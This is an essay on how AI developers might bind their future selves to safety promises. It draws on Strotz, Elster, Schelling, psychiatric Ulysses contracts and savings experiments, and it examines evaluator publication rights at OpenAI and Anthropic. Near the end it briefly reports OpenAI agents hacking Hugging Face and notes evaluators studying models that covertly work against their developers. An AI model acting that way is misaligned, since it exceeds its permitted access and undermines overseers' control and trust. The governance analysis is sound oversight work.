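# Self-binding by AI firms: precommitment, bonds, escrow and entrenched rules

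## What does it mean for a firm to bind its future self?

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to make a later choice impossible, slower or subject to a penalty, because one expects to choose badly. People do it when they lock savings away until retirement, and legislatures do something similar when they write into a constitution a rule that a simple majority cannot repeal. It has become a practical question for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, several of which have promised to hold back a dangerous system even if doing so hurts them. When they have to keep that promise, the people in charge may want to break it, and they may not be the people who made it.

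The usual illustration of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in Samuel Butler's translation (1900). Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he tells his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He then stops their ears with wax. The song tempts him as he feared, and he signals to his men with a frown to free him, but two of them, Eurylokhos and Perimedes, add more rope. The crew untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

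The parts of any self-binding appear in the story. Ulysses makes a promise (to sail on) and expects a temptation (the song). The ropes are the restraint, which makes the promise harder to break. The crew are the enforcer, the outside party with the power to make him keep his word, and the wax keeps them from being tempted too. There is also a way out, because Ulysses would starve if the crew never released him after the danger had passed.

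Later in the same book the crew rely on an oath alone. On the island where the sun-god keeps his cattle, Ulysses makes them swear not to kill a single animal. Contrary winds hold them there for a month and the food runs out. While Ulysses is asleep inland, Eurylokhos, who had dependably tightened the ropes, talks the others into slaughtering the best cows. He knows the likely penalty and says he would rather drown at once than starve slowly. Zeus wrecks the ship, and only Ulysses survives. The temptation was foreseeable and the punishment heavy, but nothing physically kept the hungry men from the cattle, and nobody was guarding the promise while Ulysses slept.

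### Time inconsistency

Ulysses is under a spell, but ordinary preferences can produce the same reversal. Economists call it time inconsistency when someone prefers one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, without learning anything new in between. Robert Strotz gave the idea its mathematical form in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which uses Ulysses' order to his crew as its epigraph.

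Suppose a woman gives full weight to anything she can have today and half weight to anything later, however much later. On day 0 she chooses between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 11. Both are in the future, so she values them at 5 and 7.5 and picks the 15. On day 10 she chooses again. The 10 is now immediate and keeps its full value, while the 15 is still a day away and counts for 7.5, so she takes the 10. She switches only because the date has changed, having learned nothing new.

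Impatience alone does not cause this. A man who halves the value of a thing for every day he must wait is far more impatient than she is, and on day 10 he too prefers the 10 to the 15. But he already preferred it on day 0, when the two sums were worth about 0.0098 and 0.0073 to him. The ratio between their values is 4 to 3 whichever day he compares them, so his preference never reverses and he has no reason to bind himself.

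Strotz showed that, in general, a person's plans survive every reconsideration only if she discounts at one constant rate. If λ(t) is the weight she gives to something t days away, this means λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. Any other way of discounting leads to what Strotz called an "intertemporal tussle". The conflict comes from weight that depends on distance from the present. If she values champagne on a particular date because it is her birthday, that weight doesn't change as the date approaches, whereas weight that comes from nearness grows.

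On Strotz's account, a person who foresees the tussle can respond in two ways. She can precommit, either by removing the option to take the 10 or by arranging a penalty for taking it. In the example, she would agree on day 0 to give up as much as 5 of the 15 to lock in the rest. A fine would have to exceed 2.5 to stop her if she paid it immediately on day 10, or 5 if it fell due later, because she would halve its value too. The other response, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to accept that she will take the 10 and never budget for the 15. The equivalent for a firm is to make only promises it expects to keep without such constraints.

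Strotz thought people would always precommit if they could be certain about the future. In his view, precommitment is rare because people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so are willing to pay for a wider choice later.

### A promise that an AI firm might want to bind

Applying the same reasoning to a company requires some terms. A frontier AI developer is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its corporate charter is the founding document, filed with a government, that sets out its purpose, its classes of shares and who votes on what. The directors on its board, normally chosen by the shareholders, appoint the chief executive and are responsible for the largest decisions. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public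 purpose. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers and must use them as the trust's founding terms direct. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented most with these forms. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, while Anthropic began as a PBC and later set up a trust with the power to elect directors.

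Suppose a developer promises that if tests show a new model could give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon, the firm will not release the model until its safeguards have passed an outside test. It is easy to foresee the firm being tempted to break this promise if a rival releases a comparable model that month and a funding round depends on releasing a competing model.

If the promise appears only in the firm's safety framework, little more than embarrassment holds the firm to it, because executives who want to break the promise can rewrite the policy first. The political scientist Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes being committed to do what a rule requires from being committed to the rule itself. His example is a government that puts a ban on subsidies to state-owned firms into the constitution. The ban stops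 the government from paying the subsidies, and the constitution stops it from quietly dropping the ban. A safety framework that management can easily amend commits the firm only in the first sense. To commit itself in the second, the firm might add a charter clause that forbids such a release without the consent of independent trustees. The trustees would enforce the clause, with a court behind them, and passing the test would lift the restriction.

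### The several selves of a firm

Strotz modelled one person who weighs outcomes differently as time passes. He remarked that this decision-maker "may be a firm or an individual", and his mathematics works well enough for both, but a firm's "preference" is whatever the people who currently hold the votes decide. Founders, directors, investors, staff and managers are replaced over time, so the firm's preference can reverse without anyone changing their mind. If a board of five adopts the promise by three votes to two, and one of the three retires in favour of a director who thinks the promise foolish, the firm now opposes it by three to two. A change of owners can do the same on a larger scale.

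Even directors who stay at the firm may change their minds as the stakes rise. They might agree to a delay when it would cost ten million dollars but balk when it would cost ten billion. This is time inconsistency only if they originally wanted to hold firm at the higher price too. If they never imagined such a price, they have learned something, and the case for holding them to their word is weaker.

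Strotz came closest to the corporate case near the end of his paper, where he imagined a family in which the oldest brother divides the yearly income of an estate. Each year the oldest dies, and the next brother takes over with his own favourites. The current head can put the estate into an irrevocable trust, or he can lavish money on his favourites now because they will be out of favour later. Founders who expect to lose control of an AI company face roughly this choice. They can entrench their safety rules, or they can spend heavily on safety while they still control the budget.

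Strotz would not say whether the earlier or the later self ought to prevail, and for a firm this is the hardest question. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc recounts asking his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew know that the song bewitches him, but a firm has no comparable reason to distrust a new chief executive. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a version of this objection to the view that a constitution binds a nation as the ropes bound Ulysses, and Kis (2009) set it out in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* in order to answer it. Waldron argued that Ulysses is one man who is sometimes lucid and sometimes deranged, whereas a political community is many people who disagree in good faith. When a later majority departs from an earlier one, only the distribution of views has changed, and nothing makes the earlier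 view the authentic one. He added that a rule imposing a delay would deal with a passing panic and leave the majority in charge.

Kis conceded that the two cases differ but denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that self-binding requires only that one decision procedure be more likely than another to reach correct decisions, not that a sane self restrain a mad one. Clear-headed people then have a reason to entrench the better procedure against easy change. Kis had representative government and constitutional courts in mind, but his argument also suits a firm. The founders need only claim that a body with no financial stake in a release will judge its dangers better than a body whose shares depend on it. That claim is open to dispute, since trustees may know much less about the model than the engineers do, but it is more modest than claiming to be wiser than their successors, and evidence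 can bear on it.

The law does not require proof that someone's later self is wrong before holding her to a promise. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People*, gives the example of an employee who has agreed not to disparage her employer and so may not voice views she later comes to hold deeply. Her new views may be sound, but she gave her word to someone in order to settle the matter in advance.

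### Binding oneself, binding successors, convincing others

Much apparent self-binding in companies is meant to bind other people. Sánchez-Cuenca calls a commitment "reflexive" when people commit themselves and "transitive" when they commit others, and observes that most real cases mix the two. The promise about weapons is reflexive as long as the people who made it expect to still be in charge when the temptation to break it arises. Once they have left, it binds their successors.

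The social theorist Jon Elster, who made Ulysses the emblem of self-binding, came to think that he had taken the political version of the metaphor too seriously. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster calls this remark extreme but probably nearer the truth than the opposite view. The French constitution of 1791, for example, barred the king from stationing troops near the assembly, but the king had no part in writing the clause, so he was not binding himself. In Elster's less obvious case, 51 per cent of a constitutional convention favour strong property rights and fear that they will soon be outnumbered, so they use their bare majority to require 67 per cent for any change. Founders who write their mission into a charter just before a large investment are in much the same position. They may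 be right about the mission, but they entrench it because they distrust other people, and the investors and managers whom it constrains can fairly ask why the founders' judgment should outlast their tenure.

A firm may also bind itself chiefly so that others will believe it, an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling developed for bargaining. Suppose one side promises to reciprocate if the other moves first. Once the other has moved, the promiser gains by breaking the promise, and because the other side foresees this, it doesn't move. An AI developer is in that position with a researcher who will join only if the firm takes safety seriously, or with a government that will hold off regulating if the firm regulates itself. A real restraint solves the problem for both sides. But a firm that only wants to be believed benefits equally from a restraint that merely looks tight, so outsiders have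 good reason to check how the rules can be amended before they read the firm's stated principles.

A firm is in one respect better placed than a nation to bind itself, because courts, regulators, trustees and contract partners lie outside it, and it can give any of them the power to enforce its commitments. Elster points out that an individual can likewise entrust his resolve to institutions beyond his control, but that nothing lies outside a society, apart from international bodies such as the IMF. A firm's commitments still depend on rules, though, which, as Sánchez-Cuenca says, are not physical devices, and so hold only as long as people with the power to enforce them choose to do so.

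Those people will also have to use judgment, unlike Ulysses' crew. This was Waldron's other objection to the analogy. The sailors carried out a precise instruction, not to untie Ulysses until the ship had passed the island, while judges who apply a constitution must interpret abstract principles and so end up governing. Similarly, if a firm promises to withhold a model until its safeguards are adequate, whoever decides what counts as adequate holds a share of the firm's power. Kis replies that instructions are only one way to keep such decision-makers in check and that others can take their place. A firm that appoints trustees therefore has to settle how much they may decide for themselves, and who can remove them if they decide badly.

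## How do individuals bind themselves, and how often does it work?

Elster built his theory of self-binding around individuals. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he says a person binds herself only if she does one thing now in order to make herself more likely to do another thing later. A smoker who throws her cigarettes away meets this condition, but one who leaves the packet at home by mistake does not. An act also doesn't count if it only adds to her later options. If she saves money to spend next year, she gives something up now but removes none of next year's choices.

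Elster added three conditions. The act must set off some process in the outside world, which rules out resolutions, or "decisions to decide". It must be easier than the later choice would have been without it, since a smoker gains nothing from a willpower course that she finds as hard as refusing a cigarette. It must also be something the person does. A man who has always lived far from any casino has not bound himself against gambling, because nobody can tell whether he would have chosen to live there for that reason.

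Elster thought resolutions could work. In his later textbook *Explaining Social Behavior*, he recalls cycling home up a steep hill and being tempted to get off and walk, just for today. He stayed on by telling himself that if he gave in today he would give in every day. Suppose someone values a reward t days away at 1/(1 + t) of its full worth. Offered 3 now or 10 in three days, they value the 10 at 2.5 and take the 3. But if they will face the same choice again six days later and treat the two choices as one, taking the small reward both times is worth 3 + 3/7, or about 3.43, while waiting both times is worth 10/4 + 10/10, or 3.5, so they wait.

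Elster calls this magical thinking, because getting off the bicycle today does not cause anyone to get off tomorrow. Such rules are also easily weakened. Kant allowed himself one pipe after breakfast, but bought bigger pipes over the years. Rules can also become absurdly rigid. Elster imagines a man who walks five miles through a blizzard to buy a toothbrush because he has sworn never to miss a night of brushing.

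### The devices

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster asks why and how people restrict their own freedom. They may do so because they fear a passion such as anger, a change in their preferences, or time inconsistency. In the closing chapter, he also counts procrastination among the temptations and quotes the prayer "Give me chastity and continence, but not yet."

The most direct way for people to bind themselves is to remove the tempting option. Someone who keeps raiding her savings can join a Christmas club, which won't release the money early. People who can't remove an option can attach a penalty to it. A former alcoholic, for example, may take disulfiram, a drug that makes him violently ill if he drinks. People can also reward the better choice, for instance by moving their savings to an account that pays more if they leave the money alone. A drinker can lock his liquor in a safe with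 a timer, so that a craving has time to pass. People can even keep themselves from knowing about a temptation. Seneca writes that Julius Caesar found letters from possible enemies to his rival Pompey and burned them so that he could not become angry at their contents.

Many of these devices need a helper who must be independent of the person giving the instructions. Samuel Taylor Coleridge hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops, where he bought opium. When the man tried to do his job, Coleridge told him that an emergency had arisen and that earlier instructions no longer mattered, and threatened to sue him for assault. Mao Zedong ordered his staff to ignore anything he said after taking sleeping pills. After taking them one night, he told an aide to invite the American table tennis team to China. The aide asked whether his words counted, and Mao said they did.

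Elster considers organisations more reliable, and his best example is a cocaine clinic in Denver that treated doctors. A doctor could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use and asking it to revoke his licence, which the clinic would post if he tested positive. He could withdraw with two weeks' notice, but if he cancelled that notice and later wanted to withdraw again, the two weeks restarted. Many of the doctors gave notice, but none let the two weeks run out. The threat of the letter being sent frightened them, and the delay kept that threat in place on the days when they wanted to escape it.

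The organisation also has to be obliged to act. A Norwegian law lets people commit themselves irrevocably to three weeks in a psychiatric institution. Elster reports that it does not seem to work, because the doctors have the right but not the duty to keep the patient. He suggests that patients would have to be able to sue a hospital that let them go early at their own request. Missouri's scheme for compulsive gamblers, begun in 1996, left less to discretion. Gamblers who joined its list were banned for life from the state's casino riverboats, and those who got aboard anyway faced a charge of criminal trespass and lost any winnings.

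### The psychiatric Ulysses contract

Psychiatry has the closest counterpart to the arrangement between Ulysses and his crew. In a self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract, a patient consents while well to treatment she expects to refuse when ill, including involuntary hospital admission. It is meant for people with episodic illnesses such as bipolar disorder, who may act against their deeply held values during a manic phase. A patient can write an ordinary advance directive alone, but a member of the treatment team signs a self-binding directive with her. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, she cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

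The Netherlands has had legislation on self-binding directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* describes the law and compares three European countries, of which only the Netherlands had explicit provisions. The patient must be at least 16, and an independent physician must confirm that she has the mental capacity to make the decision. She writes the directive with the professional who treats her. It must state which circumstances trigger involuntary treatment, what the treatment will be, how long it may last and when it must stop. Germany has no such provisions, although ordinary advance directives are binding there. Some other jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for self-binding directives.

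The patient's own doctor cannot decide alone that the trigger has been met. *Compulsory treatment at home* describes the general Dutch procedure for compulsory care, in which a psychiatrist writes a report that draws on the care plan and an independent colleague's second opinion, and a public prosecutor acts on it. A judge then holds a hearing, which the patient attends, and decides which forms of treatment to allow. These steps offer serious protection, but authorising treatment under a self-binding directive can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic patient may have done the damage she was trying to prevent. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that very few patients complete a directive and that doctors rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one.

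Even a fast procedure would leave doctors with a dilemma about when to step in. If they wait until the patient has plainly lost the capacity to decide, they lose much of the benefit of planning ahead, but if they step in at the first signs, they may overrule someone who can still decide for herself. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, name this as the main obstacle to a model that would work both in the clinic and in law.

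The researchers also surveyed patients. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Asked whether an advance care plan should be respected even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, and 90 (10 per cent) said definitely or probably no. The researchers analysed the written reasons of 565 respondents. Of the 463 who were in favour, 411 said that illness distorted their thinking, and one wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

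Those patients have an answer to Pelc's question about which Ulysses to trust, but others think the later self has as much authority as the earlier one. Of the 65 respondents who rejected self-binding and gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was valid. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further, rejecting the concept of impaired capacity and calling for an end to involuntary treatment.

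The survey cannot settle this dispute. Only about 5.6 per cent of the mailing list replied, including carers, and people who like planning ahead were probably likelier to reply. Most respondents were presumably well when they replied, so the survey mainly measures whether people who are well think their decisions should bind them when they are ill. On the other side, 36 per cent of the supporters of self-binding had been detained at least once, against 25 per cent of the opponents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if compulsion turned people against it.

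The objection is stronger when the illness leaves the person able to decide. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* assumes that compulsory care is justified mainly when a patient lacks the competence to choose, and opposes the contracts for patients with this disorder. If a patient understands her situation and has changed her mind, supporters need a reason to prefer her earlier decision other than that she made it first. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and found that one reason in favour of the directives was the patient's own autonomy. King's College London's summary of that review, *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives*, says that pilot schemes should include informed consent, an assessment of capacity, help with drafting and independent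 review.

### What happens when researchers offer people a contract

In three field experiments in the Philippines, researchers chose at random who would be offered a commitment. This let them measure how many people accepted and estimate how those people would have fared without it. We can't learn either from the stories about Coleridge and the Denver doctors.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank, then offered 710 of them an account that locked up their money until a date or balance they chose. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so the lock was its only attraction. Of those offered the account, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer, including those who turned it down, than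 in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed the kind of reversal that Strotz described were more likely to accept, which suggests that some people know they have the problem.

Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a harsher deal. Those who signed up paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11 per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed up. Smokers who received the offer, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass at six months, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer did nothing for the smokers who declined it, the effect on those who signed up was about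 27 points (3 divided by 0.11), which is large for an attempt to quit smoking.

For *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income clients an account in which they promised to save in regular instalments, choosing their own plan and their own penalty for falling behind. Average savings rose substantially, but 55 per cent of the clients who opened the account defaulted. John concluded that most had probably chosen a contract that harmed them, because the penalty was too small to overcome their lack of self-control.

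This can happen to the woman who gives half weight to anything in the future, and who needs a fine of more than 2.5 to make her wait for the 15 instead of taking the 10. Suppose she knows she is impatient but thinks she gives the future a weight of 0.6. She expects to value the 15 at 9 when the day comes, so she signs a contract with a fine of 1.5, which looks like more than enough. On the day she values the 15 at only 7.5, which is less than the 8.5 she gets by taking the 10 and paying the fine. She takes the 10 and ends up 1.5 worse off than she would have been without the contract.

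A penalty that is too weak can leave a person worse off than no penalty. People who partly understand their weakness are most at risk, because those who see no problem won't sign up, and those who understand it fully will choose a large enough penalty or stay away. John's data fit this pattern, since clients who showed signs of understanding their own impatience were less likely to open the account, and less likely to default if they did.

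Few people choose the strict devices, even where many approve of them in principle. Three American states offer covenant marriage, which couples may leave only after a longer separation. According to Elster, under 1 per cent of those who marry in these states choose it. Strotz's point about uncertainty no doubt explains some of this reluctance. But people who decline may also be wrong about how they will behave, and we can't tell these explanations apart from take-up figures alone.

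### What carries over to firms

The experiments used triggers that nobody could dispute, such as a date, an account balance or a laboratory test for cotinine. The psychiatric trigger depends on a judgment about someone who will contest it, and the Dutch legislators added so many checks that it may operate too late. An AI firm's promise to hold back a dangerous model lies between the two. Its staff can score a model on a test, but somebody must decide which tests matter and what score is too high, and managers under pressure to release will argue about both. A firm can have some of that argument early by fixing the tests and thresholds before it has a model to release. It will then sometimes hold back a model that turns out to be harmless, much as early treatment sometimes overrules a patient who was still thinking clearly.

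A bigger penalty is not always better. *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2010) gives the example of a dieter whose chance of losing thirty pounds in a year rises from 10 to 40 per cent if she stands to forfeit $10,000. She still has a 60 per cent chance of failing, so the promise costs her $6,000 on average for an extra 30 points of success. It is worth making only if she would pay more than $20,000 to reach her goal. A firm has to make the same calculation without knowing how large the temptation will be. A fine that looks severe when the firm is small may amount to a few days' revenue by the time it matters, which puts the firm in the position of John's clients. The firm could avoid this by tying the forfeit to revenue or to the value of the release.

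Elster's condition that the first step be easier than the later one also applies to firms. A firm can easily accept a severe restraint while it has no dangerous model and no rival close behind, but accepting one gets harder with each step towards a release. The experiments suggest that few firms will bind themselves this early unprompted, and that some of those that do will choose terms too mild to hold them. That evidence comes from small savers and smokers, so it deserves only modest weight, but companies are not obviously better at predicting their own behaviour under pressure.

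A patient with bipolar disorder usually recovers, and can then say whether she is glad that her doctors overruled her and revise the directive accordingly. But when new managers replace a firm's founders, the earlier outlook may never return, so the same people never look back and judge the restraint.

When someone breaks a promise to herself, she bears the penalty. The smoker in the Philippines lost his own deposit, and the Denver doctor would have lost his own licence. When a firm forfeits money, its shareholders bear the loss, while the executives who chose to break the promise may collect a bonus for releasing a model. A penalty that would deter an individual can therefore fail to deter a firm unless it also affects the decision-makers' pay, shares or jobs.

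## Why can losing an option make a promise believable?

The smokers' deposits in the Philippines would have worked just as well in secret, because each smoker only needed to influence himself. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling studied restraints meant to influence someone else. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The idea came to him in graduate school, and in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he recalls seeing it confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

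One of his examples is a buyer haggling over a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The seller would accept as little as $16,000. The buyer can insist that he will pay no more than that, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this and settles for $16,000.

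### A game of trust

A firm that makes a safety promise usually wants cooperation rather than a better price, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose a government decides whether to trust an AI firm's promise, and the firm then decides whether to keep it. The table below shows the payoffs, and its last column shows what the firm gets if a court fines it 2 for breaking its word.

| Outcome | Government | Firm | Firm, with a fine of 2 |
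|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, and the firm keeps its word | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust, and the firm breaks its word | −1 | 3 | 1 |

Without the fine, a firm that has won the government's trust gets 2 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it, so it breaks its word. The government can predict this. It expects −1 if it trusts the firm and 0 if it doesn't, so it withholds trust. Both sides get 0, although each would have got 2 if the government had trusted the firm and the firm had kept its word.

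With the fine, the firm would get only 1 for breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise, the government trusts it, and each side gets 2. The firm is 2 better off than it would be without the fine, which it never has to pay. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect. With a fine of 0.5, the firm would get 2.5 for breaking its promise, more than the 2 it gets for keeping it, so the government would still distrust it.

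The woman in Strotz's example needed a restraint because her preferences reversed, but this firm's preferences stay the same. Even when it makes the promise, it would most like to win the government's trust and then break its word. A restraint known only to its managers would therefore not make the promise believable to the government, however tight it was.

Schelling found the same logic in company law. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and it is a privilege because lenders would avoid a company they couldn't sue. He wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". He contrasts the company with a kidnap victim whose captor would like to let her go, if she could believably promise not to identify him. She would gladly promise, but he can't rely on her word because nothing would happen to her if she broke it. Schelling's grim suggestion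 is that she do something in front of him that he could later use to blackmail her.

### Threats and promises

Threats raise the same problem. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, describes how hard it was for the United States to convince other states that it would go to war over the commitments it took on around the world after 1945. A government that threatens massive retaliation against a small encroachment won't want to retaliate once the encroachment has happened. Schelling's solution was for the government to arrange matters in advance so that it would have to retaliate, or would lose too much by backing down.

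A firm has to keep a promise that works, whereas it never has to carry out a threat that works, because the other side gives way. In the game, keeping the promise means giving up the extra payoff of 1 the firm could have gained by cheating. A firm may therefore find a promise easy to make and still resent it each time it has to keep it.

Threats and promises also differ in who can release the person making them. A threat fails if its target can cancel the commitment, so Schelling has the threatener commit to a third party. A promise is a commitment to the other side, which can waive it. That is reasonable when only the other side has an interest in the promise, but safety promises are often made to one party for the benefit of another.

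### Ways of giving up the option

Schelling describes an army that burns the bridges behind it. The army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this will expect a fight. People can use the same method to support a promise. Schelling suggests that two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may have to destroy its military usefulness. Similarly, an AI firm that promises not to train its models on customers' conversations can delete the conversations.

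Another method is to hand the decision to an agent with fixed instructions. A house buyer whose board cannot meet again for months could send someone authorized to pay no more than $16,000. Some police forces gave their officers numbered tickets that nobody could erase, so once an officer had written down the licence number, the driver could not talk him out of the ticket. An agent may also have its own reasons to be firm. An insurance company will sue where a private citizen would settle, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An AI firm could tell an outside evaluator to publish its report on a fixed date, whatever management says in the meantime.

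A firm can also stake its reputation. Suppose the government and the firm play the trust game every year, with no fine, and the government never again trusts a firm that has broken its word. Breaking a promise earns the firm 3 once and nothing afterwards, while keeping its promises earns 2 every year. If the firm values each year's payoff at a fraction d of the previous year's, keeping its word is worth 2/(1 − d), which is at least 3 when d is at least a third. So reputation can keep even a fairly impatient firm to its word. But if breaking the promise would earn 10 this year instead of 3, d has to be at least 0.8. A firm that fears bankruptcy, or thinks the next model will decide who wins the market, may value later years less than that.

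Schelling thought people could build trust by dividing a large promise into small ones. If two donors each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, whoever pays second may be tempted to cheat. If they give in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. An AI firm could likewise open its systems to outsiders in stages, but this works only if the firm is not much more tempted to cancel the last stage than the earlier ones.

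### Letting evaluators publish without approval

Schelling's examples suggest that a restraint makes a promise believable when it meets four conditions. The other side must see the restraint, understand what would count as a breach, and know about it before acting, and the promiser must be unable to undo it quietly. We can apply these conditions to a promise about outside evaluators, the independent researchers who examine a firm's models and safeguards. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. The firms will be tempted to break this promise when an evaluator writes something damaging.

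The public can't normally see whether an evaluator is free to publish without the company's approval, because that depends on a private contract. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed how OpenAI had checked whether someone could retrain one of its models for harmful uses. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it at the top of the review.

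An evaluator can also disclose what the firm removed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement helps readers see the firm's interference, although they still have to trust the evaluator's view of what is important.

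A promise can be public and still be too vague to believe. Schelling's example was the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies. The plan was not believable because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received a bonus. The phrase "without editorial control" has a similar weakness if the firm may still remove confidential material. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that information the firms consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

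METR's review is a small example of this overlap. METR had recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classing a model as dangerous. In discussing OpenAI's response, METR mentioned differences between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so, and says its conclusions did not change.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, agreed to narrower terms for a four-month assessment inside OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The restriction on motive is sensible but hard to enforce, because outsiders can't observe why OpenAI wants a passage removed. Schelling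 advises tying such bargains to something observable, even if it isn't quite what one cares about. OpenAI could, for example, list in advance the kinds of information it may remove and agree to a limit on how much.

The promise also has to be binding before the other side relies on it. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post, each committed as soon as he signs. Both may commit to incompatible positions before either letter arrives, so neither commitment influences the other person. In the evaluators' case, the announcement came before the restraint. In late September 2026, AI executives signed a White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not say how it should work. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

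Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. But the talks were still going on, so any official who decided in September to leave evaluation to the firms was relying on terms nobody had yet agreed to. Evaluators have the most bargaining power before they send anyone to the firm, since after that they have spent their time and the firm still controls the data.

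The house buyer's bet fails the last condition. The seller can offer the person holding the bet a few hundred dollars to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the holder refuses. The holder collects nothing from a sale at $16,000, so he should take the money. Schelling suggests that the buyer bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

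An evaluator's right to publish has the same flaw, because the evaluator can agree to give it up, perhaps in the hope of being invited back. OpenAI has signed agreements with four assessors, but this may not provide Schelling's first remedy because the assessors have different tasks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. If one assessor agreed to keep quiet, the others might have nothing to report on the same subject.

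Anthropic's approach leaves a different gap. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models operate. There may be good reasons for a trial period, but the firm could regain its veto without breaking any promise by replacing an established evaluator with a new one. If the firms published these contracts and could change them only after public notice, outsiders would at least see either move.

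### Tying hands and sinking costs

A firm can also try to prove its sincerity by spending money. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can convince other states that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that will lose them support at home if they back down. Or they can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops. Leaders who tie their hands are penalised only if they fail to follow through, while leaders who sink costs bear them at once, whatever they do later. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) accordingly treats tying hands as a form of commitment and sinking costs as a form of signalling.

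Suppose that in the trust game the firm, instead of accepting a fine, spends 1 on a safety laboratory before the government decides. It then gets 1 if it keeps its promise and 2 if it breaks it. It still gets 1 more by breaking its promise, so the laboratory has not changed what it will do.

The government might still learn from the spending what kind of firm this is, if a firm that cares about safety would enjoy having the laboratory and a cynical one would not. But the government can't infer this from the expense alone. An honest firm gains 2 by winning the government's trust, and one that plans to cheat gains 3. If neither firm values the laboratory itself, the cheat would be willing to spend more on looking trustworthy.

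Many of the gestures AI firms make are sunk costs. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that when both firms' leaders called for tighter rules on 30 November, they pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. The pauses are some evidence that the firms will accept losses for safety, but they don't make going ahead next time any less attractive, except by raising expectations.

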